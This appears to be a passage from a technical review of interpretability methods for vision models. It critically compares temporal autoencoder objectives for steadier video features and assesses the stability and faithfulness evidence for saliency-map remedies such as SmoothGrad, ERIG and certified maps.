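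| Features | Autocorrelation | Action accuracy | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model activity | 0.435 | 17.4% | – |
| Standard autoencoder | 0.277 | 19.1% | 0.454 |
| Running average, 30% weight on the current frame | 0.280 | 7.1% | – |
| Running average, 50% weight on the current frame | 0.210 | 7.8% | – |
| Top 64 from the current and previous frames | 0.150 | 8.2% | – |
| Temporal objective | 0.299 | 20.2% | 0.320 |
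| Temporal objective with grouped features | 0.462 | 20.0% | 0.281 |

Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that simple smoothing makes features steadier but much less informative. Their table supports the loss of information but not the gain in steadiness, since one smoothing method barely changed the autocorrelation and the other two lowered it. A running average normally raises autocorrelation, so these baselines need checking before anyone rules out simple smoothing.

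The learned objectives did better on both measures, but their features captured less of the model's activity. In the steadiest version, reconstruction fell from 0.454 to 0.281.

With the temporal objective, removing the ten features that the classifier weighted most heavily cut its accuracy from 20.2% to 10.9%, while removing ten random features had no such effect. This shows that the added classifier relied on those features, but not that DINOv2 itself did. The temporal objective assumes a nearly still camera, such as one fixed above a counter. If the camera shakes, the same position in the image may show the jug in one frame and the wall in the next.

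### Which remedies have faithfulness tests

ERIG and the certified maps have the best evidence on both stability and faithfulness, but only for small changes to photographs. The two retraining methods used realistic corruptions, but neither study tested whether the maps were faithful.

| Remedy | Evidence on stability | Evidence on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Mixed once scores correct for scale | Low insertion scores in the ERIG comparison |
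| ERIG | Strong for small random changes | Good, but only for the order of pixels |
| Certified maps | A guarantee for very small changes | Deletion test, with the best results for RISE and LRP |
| Debiased-CAM | Closer to the clean map under blur, colour and lighting changes | No masking test |
| AR2 | Eight example images | None; the scores measure accuracy |
| Temporal objective for autoencoders | Steadier features on clean video | Lower reconstruction; feature removal tested only on an added classifier |
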